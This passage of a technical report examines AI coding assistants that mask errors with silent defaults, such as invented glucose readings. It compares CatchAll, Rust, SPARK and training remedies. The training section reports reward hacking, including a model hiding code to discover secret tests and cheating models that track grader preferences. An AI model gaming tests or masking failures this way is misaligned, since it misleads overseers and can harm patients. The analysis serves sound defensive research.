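An assistant may write a catch-all because it lacks information about which exceptions a call can raise. The tool *CatchAll* supplies this information for Java, drawing on about 120,000 exception handlers in 3,200 open-source Android apps.

1. It records which exceptions programmers catch around each library call. This gives it a table of calls and the exceptions they are likely to raise.
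2. For a new piece of code, it follows the chain of function calls through the repository's files, because the exception may start several calls away.
3. It looks up those calls in the table and asks a language model to choose the likeliest exception.
4. It retrieves the 20 most similar handlers from existing projects and has the model turn them into a template.
5. The model fills in the template for the new code.

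The table compares the tool with simply asking the same model, GPT-4o, for a handler.

| Measure | Direct prompt | *CatchAll* |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same exception type as the human programmer | 39.2% | 53.6% |
| Similarity to the human handler's code, from 0 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Overlap with what the human handler does | 46.8% | 60.1% |
| Passed the unit tests | 13% | 29% |

The list of calls and exceptions contributed most. Without it, the share of handlers that passed the tests fell from 29% to 9%. The tests covered only 100 handlers in four apps. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might need less help.

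Three of the four measures score a model's error handler by its similarity to the one a person wrote. The overlap measure is the number of actions the two handlers share, such as logging, retrying or passing the exception on, divided by the number of distinct actions across both. If the human handler logs the error and returns a default, a model's handler that logs the error and raises it again scores one in three, even where raising it would be safer. The unit tests check whether the app behaves as its developers expected, which in an Android app often means that it doesn't crash.

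The tool's own example of a template shows the risk. The template logs the exception and then assigns a default fallback to the variable that the failed call should have filled. For a post editor in the WordPress app, that is sensible. The tool replaced a call that could fail with another way of getting the text, and the user kept writing. For a glucose sensor, the same template gives:

```java
try {
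    glucose = sensor.query();
} catch (TimeoutException e) {
    log.warn(e);
    glucose = 110;
}
```

The researchers also criticize a rival tool for always passing exceptions on to the caller. In a sensor driver, passing them on is usually right. A medical device company could build a similar tool from its own reviewed handlers and hazard analysis, which would give the model better examples to copy.

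In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), models add checks that raise a library's own exception, which exposes failures instead of masking them. In one case, the model put the check for a failed web request in the right place but used names that don't exist in the project, so the code didn't compile. This error is fairly harmless because the programmer finds out immediately.

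### Languages that make errors harder to ignore

In Rust, a function that can fail usually returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error. The caller can't use the value without deciding what to do about the error.

```rust
fn read_glucose() -> Result<u32, SensorError> { /* ... */ }

let dose = correction(read_glucose());                 // does not compile
let dose = correction(read_glucose()?);                // passes an error to the caller
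let dose = correction(read_glucose().unwrap_or(110));  // compiles, invents a reading
```

The first line uses a result without checking whether the call worked. C allows this mistake, but the Rust compiler rejects it. The third line is a silent fallback, which the compiler accepts because the programmer has decided what to do about the error. The compiler can't check whether that decision is right. When the caller doesn't need a value back from a function, as with an order to the pump, Rust only warns about an ignored error, and `let _ = pump.deliver(units);` removes the warning.

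Java has had a weaker version of this requirement for decades. Its compiler makes callers either catch certain exceptions or declare that they pass them on. Programmers wrote so many empty handlers to satisfy it that SEI CERT made a rule against them. A model that learned from that code could likewise satisfy Rust's compiler with code that ignores the error.

Rust's approach still has two advantages over exceptions. The default value appears at the call where the error arises, so reviewers can find it and linters can ban `unwrap_or` by name, although an assistant could write the same default with a `match` statement. The default also applies only to that call, whereas a `try` block catches exceptions from every call inside it. *LACUNA* (2026) presents a language design in which programs request code from a model while they run. A handler around one request also catches failures from unrelated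 requests nested inside it, so the design offers an alternative that returns each failure as a value.

Go also returns errors as values, but its compiler doesn't force callers to check them. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app, developed with Claude Code, that was supposed to update itself when a concert began. One change made the database return times as text, and a later change made the program expect a time value. The conversion failed silently, so the program found no concerts to update. The feature did nothing for 48 hours, and there was no alert or test to reveal the failure.

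A team can use Rust's types to make an invented reading much harder to write.

```rust
pub struct Measured { mg_dl: u32, taken_at: Instant }   // private fields

fn correction(g: Measured) -> Dose { /* ... */ }
```

Only code in the sensor's module can create a `Measured`, because its fields are private. `unwrap_or(110)` no longer compiles, since 110 is a number and the dose calculation accepts only a measurement. An assistant would have to edit the sensor module to invent a reading, and the team can require human review of any such edit. The measurement includes a timestamp because the program could still reuse an old one.

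The tools for SPARK, a version of Ada for high-integrity software, can prove mathematically that a program will never divide by zero, overflow a number or read past the end of an array, as long as the program's stated assumptions hold. They would have flagged the conversion that destroyed Ariane 5, because nothing in the code guaranteed that the number would fit. But a program without run-time errors can still mask failures.

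```ada
subtype Level is Integer range 0 .. 1_000;

function Correction (Glucose, Target, Sensitivity : Level) return Integer is
begin
   if Sensitivity = 0 then
      return 0;                       --  silent default
   end if;
   return Integer'Max (0, (Glucose - Target) / Sensitivity);
end Correction;
```

The proof fails without the `if` because the sensitivity might be zero. Adding the `if` makes the proof succeed, but a patient whose settings are missing then gets no insulin and no warning. An assistant whose only goal is to satisfy the prover could easily choose this solution. The better solution is to declare `Pre => Sensitivity > 0`, a condition that every caller must meet. The tools then check each caller, and a missing sensitivity must be handled higher up, in code that can sound an alarm. If engineers also specify, as for the brake function, that missing data must produce an error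 status, the tools will reject the silent default.

These languages also address only part of the problem. Rewriting a certified C or C++ product is expensive, and a pump's phone app or a carmaker's simulator will probably stay in other languages.

### Changing the training

If training on test results teaches models to hide errors, a company could add tasks in which a sensor or disk fails, then reward code that reports the specified error and penalise code that returns a false default value. Nobody appears to have published results from such training.

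Rewarding a model only for raising errors would probably teach it another bad habit. Suppose the requirements call for a fallback, such as a preset basal rate, in a share w of the tasks and an error in the rest.

score for always using a fallback = w

score for always raising an error = 1 − w

With w = 0.5, both habits score 0.5, and only a model that reads the requirements can score 1. The right behaviour in the *ParanoiaEval* pairs similarly depends on one fact. Trainers could build pairs in which that fact is a sentence in the specification.

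Ouatiti and colleagues suggest using static analysers to set rewards, so that a model loses points for code paths without logging. This takes fewer resources than causing failures, but it would reward any code that satisfies the analyser, so a model could learn to add a log line to every handler and still return 110.

Models may also learn what the grader checks without learning to report failures in general. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. In their tests, swapping the grader's supposed preference changed the behaviour of the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. They also cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what the secret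 tests contained. Tests for false defaults would therefore need to vary, and a company should test the trained model on kinds of failure that it left out of training.

Manufacturers can train only models whose weights they can obtain, and the results may be uneven. When AUMOVIO trained Qwen3 32B further on its own code, breaches of the company's coding rules fell in C++ but rose in C.

### Ranking the remedies

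Language rules have the strongest evidence, though it comes from how compilers and provers work, not from experiments with AI assistants. Automatic checks come second because researchers have shown that they find real faults. Instructions come third because several studies measure how often agents follow them, but none isolates error handling. *CatchAll* was tested in a controlled comparison, but most of its measures could give a good score to code that masks a failure. Training has no results to support it.

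| Remedy | What it can prevent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rust or SPARK | Using a result without checking for an error; in SPARK, also run-time errors | Deliberate defaults, unless types or requirements exclude them |
| Linter gates | Broad or empty handlers, and any other pattern the team can define | Narrow handlers with false values, and alarms that reach nobody |
| Instructions | Possibly most silent fallbacks, if agents obey this rule as often as others | Every case in which the agent ignores or misreads the rule |
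| Better information, as in *CatchAll* | Handlers for the wrong exception | Bad habits in the human code that the tool copies |
| Training | Potentially the habit itself | Unknown |
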